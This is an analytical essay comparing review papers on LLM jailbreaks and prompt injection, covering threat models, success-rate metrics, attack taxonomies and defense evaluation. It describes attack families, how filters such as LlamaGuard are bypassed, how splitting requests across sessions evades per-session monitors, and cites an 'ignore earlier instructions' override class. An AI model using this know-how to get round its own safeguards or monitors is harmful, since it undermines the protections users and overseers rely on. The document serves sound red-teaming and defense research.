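The label "SoK" mixes three properties: the venue, peer review and a critical method. The venue determines the standards a paper had to meet. The IEEE Symposium, for instance, judges SoK papers by separate criteria. Peer review means independent researchers approved the paper before publication. A critical method means the authors tested or challenged the claims they collected, which readers can check only by reading the paper.

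A paper can have any of these properties without the others. *Mobile Security Catching Up?* was peer reviewed at a computer security venue but was descriptive. Hong and colleagues ran experiments, but their paper has no confirmed acceptance. Xu and colleagues also ran experiments, and their paper was peer reviewed, but outside computer security and without the "SoK" label.

arXiv's rule concerns only peer review. A survey that repeats published success rates without checking them qualifies once a journal or conference accepts it, while an unpublished critique of those same success rates has to wait if moderators consider it a review. Older surveys such as JailbreakZoo and the Yi survey reached arXiv before the rule, so their presence there shows only that a moderator let them in.

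This makes it harder to compare how well reviews last. If the guardrail SoK outlasts the Yi survey, the cause could be its experiments, the reviewers' corrections or the committee's choice of a paper that was already stronger. The papers by Hong and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues are useful here because they combine the properties differently. If both last as well as the IEEE Symposium papers, the experiments probably matter more than the label or the venue.

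## Stating who the attacker is and what counts as success

Every success rate for a jailbreak or prompt injection applies to a particular attacker. A customer with a chat window and a researcher with a copy of the model's parameters can get very different results from the same model. Careful authors therefore begin with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, what resources the attacker has, what the defender can do, and what result counts as a success. An "SoK" label or publication at a security conference doesn't guarantee that a paper's threat model is complete.

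### The parts of a threat model

An attacker's goal determines which outputs count as success. Shayegani and colleagues list three goals, which are making a model's output worse, breaking its alignment, and controlling what it generates, such as insecure code that harms whoever runs it. One offensive reply on any subject is enough for someone who wants to embarrass a company, but someone who wants weapon instructions needs a correct answer to a particular question. Shayegani and colleagues add that some researchers attack models to learn about their worst-case behavior, whether or not a real attacker would try the same thing. Results from such studies can look alarming to readers who assume a realistic attacker.

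An attacker's knowledge is separate from their access, since they may know which filter a company uses without seeing any of the model's parameters. Damianakis and Psounis assume an attacker who knows what kind of application the hidden instructions set up (a chatbot, an assistant or an agent) but not the exact wording of those instructions. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines knowledge and access by defining a stronger "white-box" adversary as one with access to model internals or defense information. This definition puts an attacker who only knows how the filter works in the same category as one who has the whole model.

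Reviews also define access differently. Yi and colleagues count retraining the model as a white-box attack and describe a study in which 100 harmful examples and an hour on one graphics processor made safety-trained models much easier to jailbreak. Feiyue Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), who did not write the attack-versus-defense study, exclude such attacks. In their *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, white-box attackers can read a model's parameters but not change them.

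Results from the robustness SoK suggest that differences in access can easily distort a comparison between models. Feiyue Xu and colleagues ran one attack, from a family that exploits signals such as the probabilities of a model's next words, against ten models. It succeeded 91–99% of the time on six models and 0–5% on the other four. They credit recent advances in alignment for the low rates. But all four resistant models are available only through their companies' interfaces, while five of the six vulnerable ones have published parameters, so the attack may have failed partly because it couldn't get the signals it needed. Better training probably explains some of the difference too, because a template-based attack that needs only ordinary queries succeeded 92.5% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper is inconsistent about what access the first attack needs,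 since one table lists it as black-box and the text calls it white-box.

A budget can limit queries, time, money or computing power. Feiyue Xu and colleagues measured the average number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) used by 13 attacks on Llama-3-8B, a small model with published parameters. The attack that used the fewest tokens averaged about 890 and succeeded 57.5% of the time. The one that used the most averaged about 444,000 and succeeded 97% of the time. An attacker could run the first attack about 500 times with the tokens needed to run the second once, but repeating it only helps if a later try can succeed where the first one failed.

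The defender's powers include what it can change and what it can see. A company that rents a model from another developer can filter the model's inputs and outputs, but normally can't inspect its internal activity. A filter's usefulness also depends on how much of the conversation it covers. In *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish monitors that cover one turn, a whole session or several linked sessions. If an attacker splits a harmful request between separate sessions, a monitor that checks each session alone may never have enough information to recognize it.

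The last part is the success test. Wang and colleagues count an attack on a guarded model as successful only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and a judge finds the output harmful. They also report how often attacks pass the guardrail, regardless of how the model responds. If the guardrail passes a malicious prompt and the model refuses it, the guardrail has failed, but the attack doesn't count as a success.

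Authors must also say what the judge compares the output with. Feiyue Xu and colleagues first say that it is the original harmful request, because the attacker's rewritten prompt may look quite different. But their formula for the success rate gives the judge the rewritten prompt. This is probably a slip in notation, but someone who followed the formula literally could get different verdicts.

### A defense that cuts success from 60% to 5%

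Suppose a company announces that its new filter has cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 60% to 5%. Researchers have measured such improvements in at least two ways, neither of which describes the attacker. Hong and colleagues subtract one rate from the other, which gives a gain of 55 percentage points. Feiyue Xu and colleagues divide the reduction by the original rate, which gives a defense success rate of 91.7%.

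The claim is strongest for an attacker who gets one try per question, uses an attack published before the filter existed, and doesn't know about the filter. That attacker fails 19 times out of 20.

Success rates also depend on whether the attacker knows about the defense. Feiyue Xu and colleagues tested LlamaGuard, a model that screens prompts, as protection for Llama-3-8B. Averaged over their 13 attacks, it removed 58% of the successes. It removed all of them for two attacks and none for two others, both of which use another language model to write the prompts. An attacker who knows that this filter is in place can use either of those last two published attacks, which work as well as they did without it. The company's 5% could rise toward 60% in the same way, but nobody can tell how far unless the testers chose or designed attacks with the filter in mind.

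Next, give the attacker more tries. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Independent tries | No filter ($p = 0.60$) | With the filter ($p = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 5 | 99% | 23% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 40% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 92% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With the filter, an attacker who needs only one success has a better-than-even chance after 14 tries. The filter raises the average number of tries needed from fewer than 2 to 20, a 12-fold increase. That may deter a casual attacker, but 20 tries with the attack that uses the fewest tokens in the robustness SoK would take only about 18,000 tokens. To hold an attacker with 1,000 tries to a 10% chance of success, the company would need to cut the success rate per try to about 0.01%, or one in 9,500.

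The 92% figure assumes that tries are independent, which is often false. The 5% could mean that the attack always works on five questions in a hundred and never works on the rest. In that case, the chance that at least one of 50 tries at a randomly chosen question succeeds is still 5%. If tries at the same question are independent but some questions are easier than others, the company's 5% could mean an average chance of success within 50 tries anywhere from 5% to 92%.

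Feiyue Xu and colleagues made ten tries at each of 12 questions with each attack and reported how much the outcomes varied. In 88 of the 156 combinations of attack and question, the variation was zero, so all ten tries succeeded or all ten failed. Further tries might still succeed where all ten failed, because an attack with a 5% chance of success on each try would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. One attack showed no variation on 11 of the 12 questions and another varied on all 12, so repetition evidently helps some attacks much more than others. The cheapest attack showed no variation on ten of the 12 questions, which suggests that running it 500 times would be poor value for money.

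Other attackers can do better than the formula suggests. Someone who will accept a harmful answer to any of the hundred questions can skip the 95 that the filter blocks and soon find one of the other five. An attacker who learns from each refusal may also improve with every try. Li and colleagues found evidence that the success of multi-turn jailbreaks depends more on how deliberately the attacker organizes the request across turns than on the number of queries. A limit of 50 queries doesn't specify how well the attacker uses them.

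Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two prompt-injection competitions achieved their objective. Many of the failures were probably early drafts by people who later succeeded, so 2% would be a poor estimate of the risk from a persistent attacker.

### How the reviews describe the attacker

Damianakis and Psounis are the most precise about which text the attacker controls. They write the model's context as

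$$C = \langle s, u, d \rangle,$$

where $s$ is the system prompt (the application's instructions), $u$ is the user's message, and $d$ is data such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. The model should follow $s$ and $u$ and treat $d$ only as material to work on. The attacker controls $u$ in direct injection and part of $d$ in indirect injection. A later researcher can identify the same three parts in a new application and test the same attacker there.

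Their formal attacker looks for the text $x$ that has the highest chance of success:

$$\sup_{x \in V^k} \Pr_{R \sim \mathrm{LLM}(\mathcal{T}(C,x))}[\mathrm{JUDGE}(R,O)=\text{True}].$$

Here $V^k$ is the set of all texts of $k$ tokens, $\mathcal{T}(C,x)$ is the context after the attacker has inserted $x$, $R$ is the model's response, and $O$ is the attacker's objective. Wang and colleagues use almost the same formula for jailbreaks. The formula describes an ideal attacker who can search every possible text. No real attacker can, since there are about $10^{250}$ texts of 50 tokens. Measured success rates come from the few texts somebody tried, so they can show that a model is vulnerable but not that it is safe. The formula limits the length of the text but not the number of tries, although the limit on tries changed the company's claim most.

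Feiyue Xu and colleagues use the most conventional threat model. Their attacker wants to get harmful output with little effort and prefers attacks that work on many prompts, tasks and models. Attackers and defenders may have black-box or white-box access. Xu and colleagues exclude attackers who can see the training data, fine-tune the model, or write the opening of its response in advance (pre-filling), so that the results reflect the model's own behavior rather than outside manipulation.

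This exclusion makes the comparison cleaner but limits how far the results apply in practice. Five of the ten models have published parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune them, and the study described by Yi and colleagues suggests that this is cheap. A low success rate on one of these models therefore applies only to attackers who use prompts alone. Readers can see this limit because the paper states the exclusion.

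The earlier surveys also vary in how they treat threat models. Shayegani and colleagues define a threat model as the combination of access, injection source, attack type and goal. Their injection sources include training data, prompts and retrieved documents. They also allow for partial access, such as knowing a model's parameters before its developer fine-tuned it. Yi and colleagues mainly sort attacks by access. Jin and colleagues group attacks by mechanism and have no section on threat models. They write the attacker's objective as a formula, but the formula selects the least probable harmful output, while the text describes selecting the most probable.

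The table compares each review's general description of the attacker. A dash means that this description omits the element, though it may appear elsewhere in the review.

| Review | Goal | Access or control | Budget | Defender's powers | Success test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shayegani and colleagues | Worse output, broken alignment or controlled output | Black-box, white-box or partial; several injection sources | — | — | — |
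| Jin and colleagues | Make harmful output more probable | Crafted input | — | — | Output that safety mechanisms would normally reject |
| Yi and colleagues | Responses that break usage policy | Black-box or white-box, including retraining | — | Change the prompt or the model | — |
| Wang and colleagues | Output that meets a harmful objective | Any prompt, refined over repeated tries | — | Inspect prompts, outputs or internal features | Guardrail allows it and judge finds it harmful |
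| Feiyue Xu and colleagues | Harmful output with little effort and wide reach | Black-box or white-box; no fine-tuning or pre-filling | Measures cost, sets no limit | Black-box or white-box | Judge finds that the response fulfills the harmful request |
| Hong and colleagues | Violate the model's constraints or order of instructions | Black-box, gray-box or white-box | Recorded with each result | Stated with each result | Judge finds the output harmful |
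| Li and colleagues | One fixed harmful objective | User's queries; sometimes internal signals | Maximum turns and queries | See a turn, a session or several sessions | Judge's score reaches a threshold within the turn limit |
| Mia and colleagues | Bypass an explicit safety policy | User input and outside content; a stronger attacker has internals or knows the defense | — | — | Unsafe final response, with unsafe intermediate steps counted separately |
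| Damianakis and Psounis | Any objective that breaks the application's policy | User's message or outside data | Length of text only | — | Judge finds that the response meets the objective |

Papers with matching entries can still disagree about what counts as success. Damianakis and Psounis count an attack as successful if it makes the support bot recommend a competitor, but Mia and colleagues would exclude that attack because it breaks no safety policy. Two teams could therefore get the same response from the same attack on the same bot and report different success rates.

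### Whether a stated attacker makes a review last

Suppose a 2024 review reports that jailbreaks defeat a certain filter. That was true for some attacker and some model, but without knowing which, a researcher in 2026 can't tell what to check. If the review had reported that an attacker with black-box access, no knowledge of the filter and 50 tries got harmful answers to 30% of a fixed list of questions, the researcher could repeat the test on a new model. The percentage would probably change, but the old result would still be a useful baseline. The researcher could attribute most of the change to the model if the attacker, the questions and the judge stayed the same.

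Hong and colleagues take this reasoning furthest by adding the query budget, any helper model and the judge's instructions to the settings behind a success rate. They consider two results directly comparable only if all the relevant settings match. They release these details with their results, so a later team can reconstruct what each attack used. Mia and colleagues ask which established findings about jailbreaks still hold for recent models and agents. A later team might want the details for this purpose, because nobody can answer that question for a finding whose attacker is unknown.

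Later researchers may be unable to confirm a result even when the original paper describes the attacker perfectly. Companies can change or withdraw the models they host, so Hong and colleagues treat results for hosted models as measurements from a particular date. Researchers can still test the same attacker on a newer model. Threat models also go out of date. One that assumes the attacker only types into a chat window is incomplete for an agent, which also takes in text from tools, stored memories and other agents.

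A more direct objection to crediting SoK papers with this advantage is that many of their threat models omit the parts that changed the company's claim. Feiyue Xu and colleagues measure the cost of attacks but set no budget for the attacker. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Mia and colleagues set one in their general descriptions. Li and colleagues are an exception, since they define success as reaching the judge's threshold within a maximum number of turns.

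The SoK papers also say little about what an attacker gains. Harmful text that anyone could find in a library counts as one success, the same as a working plan that the attacker couldn't have obtained elsewhere. The gain is clearer in prompt injection, where Damianakis and Psounis cite a confirmed attack that stole data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything. Even so, they leave the attacker's goal out of their taxonomy because they want to classify how attackers construct the text. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the taxonomy can't rank attacks by the harm they do.

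This objection weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. If the attacker's access and the success test are clear, a later researcher can choose how many tries to allow and rerun the attack. However, the new result can't be compared with the old one until someone works out how many tries the original testers allowed.

Machine learning researchers, including Gilmer and colleagues in 2018 and Carlini and colleagues in 2019, had also already called for explicit threat models, so it is hard to claim these as a security tradition that the field lacked. Research on fooling image classifiers even set a precise limit on the attacker. As Shayegani and colleagues explain, the attacker could change an image only by a small amount, often written $\epsilon$, because otherwise they could replace it with a different picture. This limit doesn't transfer well to jailbreaks, because a person typing into a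 chatbot has no need to keep the prompt close to an innocent original. Reviewers have to count queries, tokens or time instead.

Whether a paper is a survey or an SoK doesn't reliably indicate how well it defines the attacker and success. Although their 2023 survey is descriptive, Shayegani and colleagues explain the attacker's goals and access more fully than Wang and colleagues do in the guardrail SoK, which gives mainly a formula and a sentence about refining prompts. But Wang and colleagues state exactly when an attack has beaten a guarded model, which someone re-testing a guardrail needs to know and which the survey's four-part definition leaves out.

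## Selecting and classifying the papers under review

After reviewers decide what kind of attacker to consider, they choose which papers to include. They search for candidates, screen out those that don't belong, code the rest (record the same features for each one) and sort them into groups. These choices affect the rest of the review, including which attacks the reviewers test again. Readers can check the choices only if the reviewers describe them, and recent SoK papers differ widely in how much they describe.

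### Searching and screening

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for work from 2022 to 2026 in Google Scholar, arXiv, the ACM and IEEE digital libraries, and two collections of machine learning and computational linguistics papers. They last updated the search in August 2026. They combined phrases such as "jailbreak attack" and "LLM agent" with terms for planning, tools and memory, and traced citations backward and forward from surveys, benchmarks and influential studies. This produced 271 candidates on attacks and 88 on defenses. After removing duplicates and work outside their scope, they had 116 attacks and 63 defenses.

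Citation tracing can find papers that keyword searches miss, because authors don't all use the same words. For example, a title search for "jailbreak" would miss *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the 2023 source of the first gradient-based attack listed in the robustness SoK.

Screening lowered the ratio of attacks to defenses from 3.1 to 1.8, because Mia and colleagues kept 43% of the attack candidates and 72% of the defense candidates. They don't report how many they dropped for each reason, so the attack literature may contain more duplicates, or they may have judged it more strictly. The counts may also have fallen partly because the candidates were "studies or methods", while the final figures are distinct methods.

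In the robustness SoK, Feiyue Xu and colleagues conclude that defensive efforts "lag far behind attacks", citing their own tables, which list 34 attacks and 20 defenses. However, they describe no search procedure, search dates or exclusion rules, and they call the listed attacks "representative", so the counts mainly reflect what they chose to include. The same problem affects their claim that three types of attack dominate the field. Their ratio of 1.7 attacks per defense is close to the 1.8 that Mia and colleagues ended up with, which gives some support to the conclusion that defenses lag, although both teams may have started from the same well-known papers.

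The IEEE Symposium's committee accepted the robustness SoK even though the paper documents no literature search. The committee's published meta-review gives three reasons for acceptance, none of which concerns how the reviewed papers were found.

Hong and colleagues document their paper selection in more detail than the robustness SoK but in less than the agentic-jailbreak SoK. They drew on earlier surveys and curated bibliographies, and last updated their collection of 272 papers in May 2026. They kept relevant papers whether or not the code was available, which guards against a bias toward attacks that are easy to run. That bias may have affected other collections (28 of the 34 attacks in the robustness SoK have public code). But they name no databases or search terms and don't report how many papers they rejected, so another team could check whether a paper is included but couldn't repeat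 the search.

Damianakis and Psounis collected datasets of attack texts rather than papers, so they could use a more mechanical rule. They accepted openly downloadable datasets released between January 2022 and May 2026 that labeled their attacks in some way, covered prompt injection, and had an MIT license, which permits redistribution; twenty datasets qualified. Anyone can repeat this selection, but a dataset's license is unrelated to how its attacks work. The rule also excludes private data, such as the logs of one prompt-injection game with over 40 million submissions. The collection has too much English and, among indirect injections, too many attacks on email assistants to represent the whole field.

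### Coding and agreement between coders

Hong and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to help them first group the papers by type of study, medium and attacker access. They then reviewed the papers by hand, assigned the detailed labels, and revised the categories over several rounds. A model can probably tell an attack paper from a defense paper easily. Attacker access is harder to classify, since even the robustness SoK contradicts itself about the access one attack needs. People may also accept a model's answer too readily when they see it before deciding for themselves. In their account of the coding, Hong and colleagues don't report how many of the groupings the reviewers changed, which would show how much the model influenced the result.

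Mia and colleagues screened their candidates manually and coded each work by features such as access, the component attacked, and whether the attack persists across sessions. They don't state in their description of the method how many people coded each work or how often the coders agreed. Agreement matters because readers can't rely on the categories if two careful people using the same definitions put the same attack in different ones.

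Damianakis and Psounis publish agreement figures, though for attack texts rather than papers. They had Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, label 8,663 texts and quote the words supporting each label. The first author labeled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's labels. The two sets of labels had a micro-F1 of 0.97 for broad classes and 0.92 for narrower techniques. Micro-F1 penalizes both missing and extra labels, and 1 is a perfect match.

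These scores are slightly inflated because one class applies to 99% of the benchmark texts. A labeler that assigned only that class to every benchmark text would score about 0.68. The model scored far higher, so it was evidently applying the definitions, but the person it agreed with had helped write them. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that they can't measure agreement between people with a single human annotator, which leaves open whether an outsider would read the definitions the same way.

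### Three rules for classifying attacks

Two families of automated attack show how much the classification rule matters. In a refinement attack, a second language model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target model's response. In a gradient attack, a program uses the target's gradients to search for a string that makes a harmful answer more likely.

Feiyue Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types, assigning each attack to only one type based on its main mechanism. Refinement attacks are "LLM-based" because they rely mainly on another language model. Gradient attacks share a category with attacks that exploit the probabilities of a model's next words. This rule is easy to use because the totals add up and a tester can pick examples from each type.

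Many attacks combine mechanisms, but a single label records only one of them. Feiyue Xu and colleagues explain why two attacks gave inconsistent results from one try to the next by pointing out that both rely on prompts written by a language model. Yet they classify one as LLM-based and the other as strategy-based, meaning that it relies mainly on a manipulative approach designed by people. A reader who compared the categories would miss the property that the authors think explains the result. Elsewhere, they cite an attack from the probability category as an example of "strategy-based and multi-round approaches". If the authors don't apply their labels consistently, other coders will probably have even more trouble doing so.

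The categories also affect which attacks researchers test. Feiyue Xu and colleagues say they chose one or two attacks from each category for their experiments, but they chose four strategy-based attacks and only one of the nine in the probability category. Their results are therefore much weaker evidence about the probability category as a whole.

Hong and colleagues give each attack every label that applies from a set of 22 subcategories. They argue that a single dominant label would hide combinations of techniques. Under their definitions, a refinement attack belongs with attacks generated by language models. A version that explores a tree of alternative prompts also counts as heuristic search, and one that divides the work among several models also counts as multi-agent collaboration. A gradient attack counts as gradient-based optimization, and also as prefix or suffix manipulation if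 its optimized string goes at the beginning or end of the prompt.

Giving an attack several labels preserves more information but makes categories harder to compare. The category totals no longer add up to the number of attacks, and two categories may share many attacks. If every attack in one category also belongs to another, no experiment on those attacks can show which of the two mechanisms makes them work. The same work can even appear under categories that assume different types of access, as when Hong and colleagues cite one work under both black-box gradient estimation and white-box prefix and suffix manipulation. The number of labels also depends on how thorough the coder is, because a missing label could mean that the attack lacks the mechanism or that nobody noticed it.

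**One axis only.** Damianakis and Psounis allow several labels too, but all of them must describe how the attacker constructed the text. They began by asking what an attacker could change in an injected text while still requesting the same thing, and they arrived at six classes:

- the instruction itself, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions
- its apparent source, such as formatting that imitates a system message
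- how easily a filter could read it
- the reason given for complying
- the situation, such as a fictional world or a role for the model to play
- the form that the response must take

The categories leave out how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants, and how the attacker found the text. Short rules decide borderline cases. For example, a claim of authority counts as apparent source if it is made through imitation formatting, and as a reason to comply if it is made in ordinary prose.

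This scheme classifies texts, so it has no class for either automated family, which are both methods of finding a text. A refinement attack could produce text in any of the six classes. Damianakis and Psounis usually classify the strings from gradient attacks as obfuscation, the class for text that is hard for a filter to read, because the strings have no ordinary meaning.

Keeping to one axis makes very different sources comparable. Damianakis and Psounis applied the same labels to thirteen benchmarks and to a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of the competition texts and 5% of the benchmark texts, and imitation of a trusted source appeared in 76% and 35%, respectively. From these figures, they conclude that adaptive attackers favor mechanisms the benchmarks underrepresent, though their evidence about such attackers comes from a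 single competition.

But the taxonomy omits things that may matter more than construction. When Damianakis and Psounis examined thirteen publicly disclosed attacks on real products, they needed at most three classes for any of them. Many of the attacks depended mainly on how the text was delivered, such as by hiding it in a comment that a human reviewer wouldn't see. Someone trying to prevent those attacks would learn more from a taxonomy of delivery methods.

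Damianakis and Psounis also tested whether a computer could find groups matching their labels without being given the labels. They used a model that turns texts into lists of numbers, instructed it to represent how each text is constructed, and grouped 4,663 benchmark texts by similarity. The groups matched the labels at 0.51, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was a modest improvement over grouping the texts by the benchmark they came from, which gave 0.40. Texts from different benchmarks with identical techniques landed in the same group in only 0.3% of pairs, compared with 15% of random pairs. The grouping evidently still depends heavily on each benchmark's wording, as Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge.

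### Where the schemes disagree

The table shows where the two families belong in five reviews. For the prompt-security SoK, it applies the published definitions.

| Review | Refinement attacks | Gradient attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Yi survey | Black-box, generated by a language model | White-box, gradient-based |
| Feiyue Xu and colleagues | LLM-based | Based on probabilities and other internal signals |
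| Hong and colleagues | Black-box, generated by a language model, plus any other label that applies | White-box, gradient-based optimization, often with prefix or suffix manipulation |
| Mia and colleagues | Black-box, through the user's input to the agent | White-box, grouped by optimization method |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Outside the taxonomy; the resulting text can belong to any class | Outside the taxonomy; the resulting text is usually obfuscation |

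The Yi survey is closest to the prompt-security SoK in how it classifies attacks, although one is a descriptive survey and the other an SoK paper. Both separate attacks by access and then by method. PIAtlas differs most from the other reviews because it classifies attacks only by their text, which removes a distinction the others treat as fundamental.

Mia and colleagues also group familiar attacks very differently from Feiyue Xu and colleagues. Three examples are a refinement attack, an attack that disguises a request as a code-completion task, and one that spells out sensitive words in pictures made of keyboard characters. Mia and colleagues put all three in one category because they all reach an agent through the user's input. Feiyue Xu and colleagues put them in three categories (LLM-based, strategy-based and flaw-based). Both groupings are valid. The first shows how an attack gets in,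 which a developer needs to know when deciding where to place a filter. The second shows how attacks work, which a researcher needs to know to invent a new one.

A reader can't combine the two reviews' totals, or work out which type of attack is most common, without first recoding every attack. Classifying gradient attacks by access causes a similar problem, because a string found with white-box access to one model can also work on a closed one, as in the transfer results that Yi and colleagues describe. A review that files the whole family under white-box attacks may mislead the maker of a closed model into ignoring gradient attacks.

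### Fitting 44 earlier schemes into six classes

Damianakis and Psounis made the most systematic attempt to connect these vocabularies. They read every taxonomy, standard and set of labels for prompt injection and jailbreaks that they could find from 2022 to September 2026, and copied the categories of 44 of them word for word. For each scheme, they asked what principle organizes it, which of their six classes it touches, and which other principles it mixes in. They matched 779 of the 1,488 categories to at least one of their classes and judged that the other 709 concern something besides construction, such as the attacker's goal.

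Every scheme the paper compares covers construction to some extent, but no two divide it in the same way. One lists 29 techniques, another lists five, and a third puts most handwritten attacks under a single heading for manual templates. Only eight of the 29 schemes in the paper's main table have a category for text that imitates a trusted source, although this construction appeared in three-quarters of the competition texts.

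Damianakis and Psounis also use the comparison to support their choice of six classes, since none of the 1,488 categories required a seventh. The large number of categories makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because they matched the categories themselves. When a category fitted none of the six classes, they had to judge whether the taxonomy needed a seventh class or the category wasn't about construction, so the taxonomy could fail the test only if they ruled against it. They decided that 48% of the categories weren't about construction. Most of those decisions may well be right, because many schemes do classify goals and delivery methods.

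Their conditions for adding a class also make a seventh unlikely. A new class must work through a mechanism that the others don't cover, appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and have a type of defense that targets it specifically. A new mechanism that no defense yet addressed would not qualify, however well it worked. The defense requirement keeps the taxonomy useful to people who build defenses, but it also means that the lack of a seventh class partly reflects which defenses exist.

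The paper calls the comparison "evidence, not proof" and makes it available in a form that others can check. A stronger test would be to ask people who had no part in designing the taxonomy to match a sample of the 1,488 categories to the six classes. If they often disagreed with the published matches, or wanted a class that doesn't exist, the claim would be doubtful. Even without that test, a researcher who knows one of the older vocabularies can use the comparison to find the corresponding terms in another.

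### Tables in which reviews compare themselves

Many reviews include a table with earlier works in the rows, features in the columns, and the new paper at the bottom. Feiyue Xu and colleagues compare their robustness SoK with 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys on 13 features. Their paper has all 13. None of the earlier works has more than eight, and four of them have only one.

This result was practically guaranteed, because the authors knew what their paper contained when they chose the columns and could make every column something that it did. An earlier paper could match it only by having all the same features, and nobody had designed one with that list in mind. One column is for attack stability, a measure that Feiyue Xu and colleagues say they introduced. None of the 28 earlier works gets credit for it, but that is not a fault in those works.

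A comparison table with different columns would favor a different paper. Hong and colleagues record how many models each paper tested, and PandaGuard, a benchmark from 2025, tested 49. The robustness SoK tested 10 and the prompt-security SoK tested 11. If the robustness SoK's table had a column for testing at least 20 models, its own row would no longer be complete. Hong and colleagues deserve credit for printing counts that put another paper ahead of theirs on models, defenses and judges. But their table also has columns for controls, such as using the same helper model for every attack, and only their own paper has every feature in the table.

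The agentic-jailbreak SoK by Mia and colleagues does the same thing. Its comparison table has a column for measuring what happens inside an agent before its final response, and only their own paper gets credit for it. The robustness SoK is complete in its own table but has gaps in the other two. Each of the three papers is the most complete in its own table, which is possible only because each table defines completeness differently.

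The marks can also be doubtful. Feiyue Xu and colleagues use only two, for covered and not covered, and don't explain how much a paper must do to count as covered. They mark the Yi survey as covering attack success, defense success, disagreement between judges and people, and differences between model versions. The table by Hong and colleagues lists no tested models, attacks, defenses or judges for the same survey. Both tables can be right if one team counts discussion of a subject and the other counts only experiments, but each table alone gives a very different idea of the survey. Feiyue Xu and colleagues also write that 20 of the 28 earlier works evaluate attacks by success rate alone, while their table seems to show 18.

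Mia and colleagues handle this better. They count an aspect as fully covered if a paper devotes a taxonomy, framework or empirical study to it, and as partly covered if the paper discusses it without making it central. Readers can use these rules to dispute a particular mark, although the rules don't address the choice of columns. Mia and colleagues also call their table "descriptive rather than a ranking".

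These tables still let authors quickly show what they think they have added to earlier reviews, but they mislead readers who treat the number of filled cells as a measure of quality. A fairer comparison would base its criteria on what users need, as Bonneau and colleagues did when they rated ways of logging in to websites, or use criteria chosen by someone with no paper in the table.

### What a broad catalogue contributes

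Descriptive surveys usually rate poorly in such tables because they run no experiments, but the SoK papers depend on them. Hong and colleagues used earlier surveys to build their collection, and Mia and colleagues followed citations from surveys to find work that their search terms might miss. A survey can help researchers gather papers even if it doesn't assess them critically.

A newcomer who wants to study attacks in languages that models handle poorly also needs to find out who has worked on them, what they called their methods and which papers came first. The robustness SoK includes only 34 attacks, chosen to represent types, so a broad survey is more likely to include an obscure but relevant paper. A survey entry stating that a paper proposed a certain method also stays true after the method stops working, whereas a success rate copied from the same paper may soon mislead.

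SoK authors who start from surveys can inherit their omissions. If the early surveys left out a line of work because it used unfamiliar terms or appeared in another field, the SoK may omit it too. Mia and colleagues reduced this risk by also searching databases. Starting from the same surveys also makes agreement between reviews less informative. When several reviews identify the same main types of attack, their authors may have reached that conclusion independently or may all have read the same lists.

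## Testing published claims by running attacks and defenses again

One template-based attack shows why some reviewers rerun published attacks instead of copying the results. Feiyue Xu and colleagues tried it on Llama-3-8B and got harmful answers to 23% of one set of requests and 2% of another. Hong and colleagues tried it on the next version of the model, Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded 90% of the time. A survey that averaged the three figures would report 38%, which is at least 15 percentage points away from each of them.

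### Why success rates from different papers can't be pooled

Hong and colleagues write the conditions behind each result as

$$\langle M, A, D, S, J \rangle,$$

where $M$ is the target model, $A$ the attack, $D$ the defense, $S$ the sample of harmful requests and $J$ the judge. The attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} Y_s,$$

where $Y_s$ is 1 if the judge finds the output for request $s$ harmful and 0 if it doesn't. The table gives cases from the two SoK papers in which the researchers changed one component and kept the attack the same.

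| What changed | Setting | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Template-based attack, same 100 requests | 42% on GPT-5.2, 97% on Qwen3-8B |
| Helper model that writes the attack's prompts | One attack on Qwen3-8B | 27% with one helper, 61% with another |
| Defense | Template-based attack on five small models | 85% with no defense, about 4% with the strongest one |
| Sample of requests | Probability-based attack on Qwen2.5-Max | 0% on one set, 74% on another |
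| Text the judge reads with each output | The same 100 saved outputs | 3% with the original request, 83% with the attacker's rewritten prompt |

Two papers usually differ in several of these ways at once, so a reader can't tell how much each difference contributes. Collecting more papers doesn't solve this, because if most of them tested the same few weak models, an average over fifty papers would still mostly reflect those models.

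### Measuring what a defense achieves

Feiyue Xu and colleagues score a defense by the share of successful attacks it removes:

$$\mathrm{DSR} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}.$$

Suppose one filter cuts the attack success rate from 80% to 20% and another cuts it from 10% to 1%. Their defense success rates are 75% and 90%, but they lower the attack success rate by 60 and 9 percentage points. The second filter isn't necessarily better, because it may have been tested on attacks that seldom worked. The defense success rate is undefined when the original attack success rate is zero, and negative when a defense raises the attack success rate.

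A filter that blocks every message has a perfect defense success rate but is useless. Wang and colleagues therefore judge guardrails by security, efficiency and utility together. They measure the delay a guardrail adds, the extra GPU memory it uses, and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests it blocks. Even a low false positive rate can matter a great deal because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand is an attack, a guardrail that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests will block about 53 harmless requests for every attack it stops.

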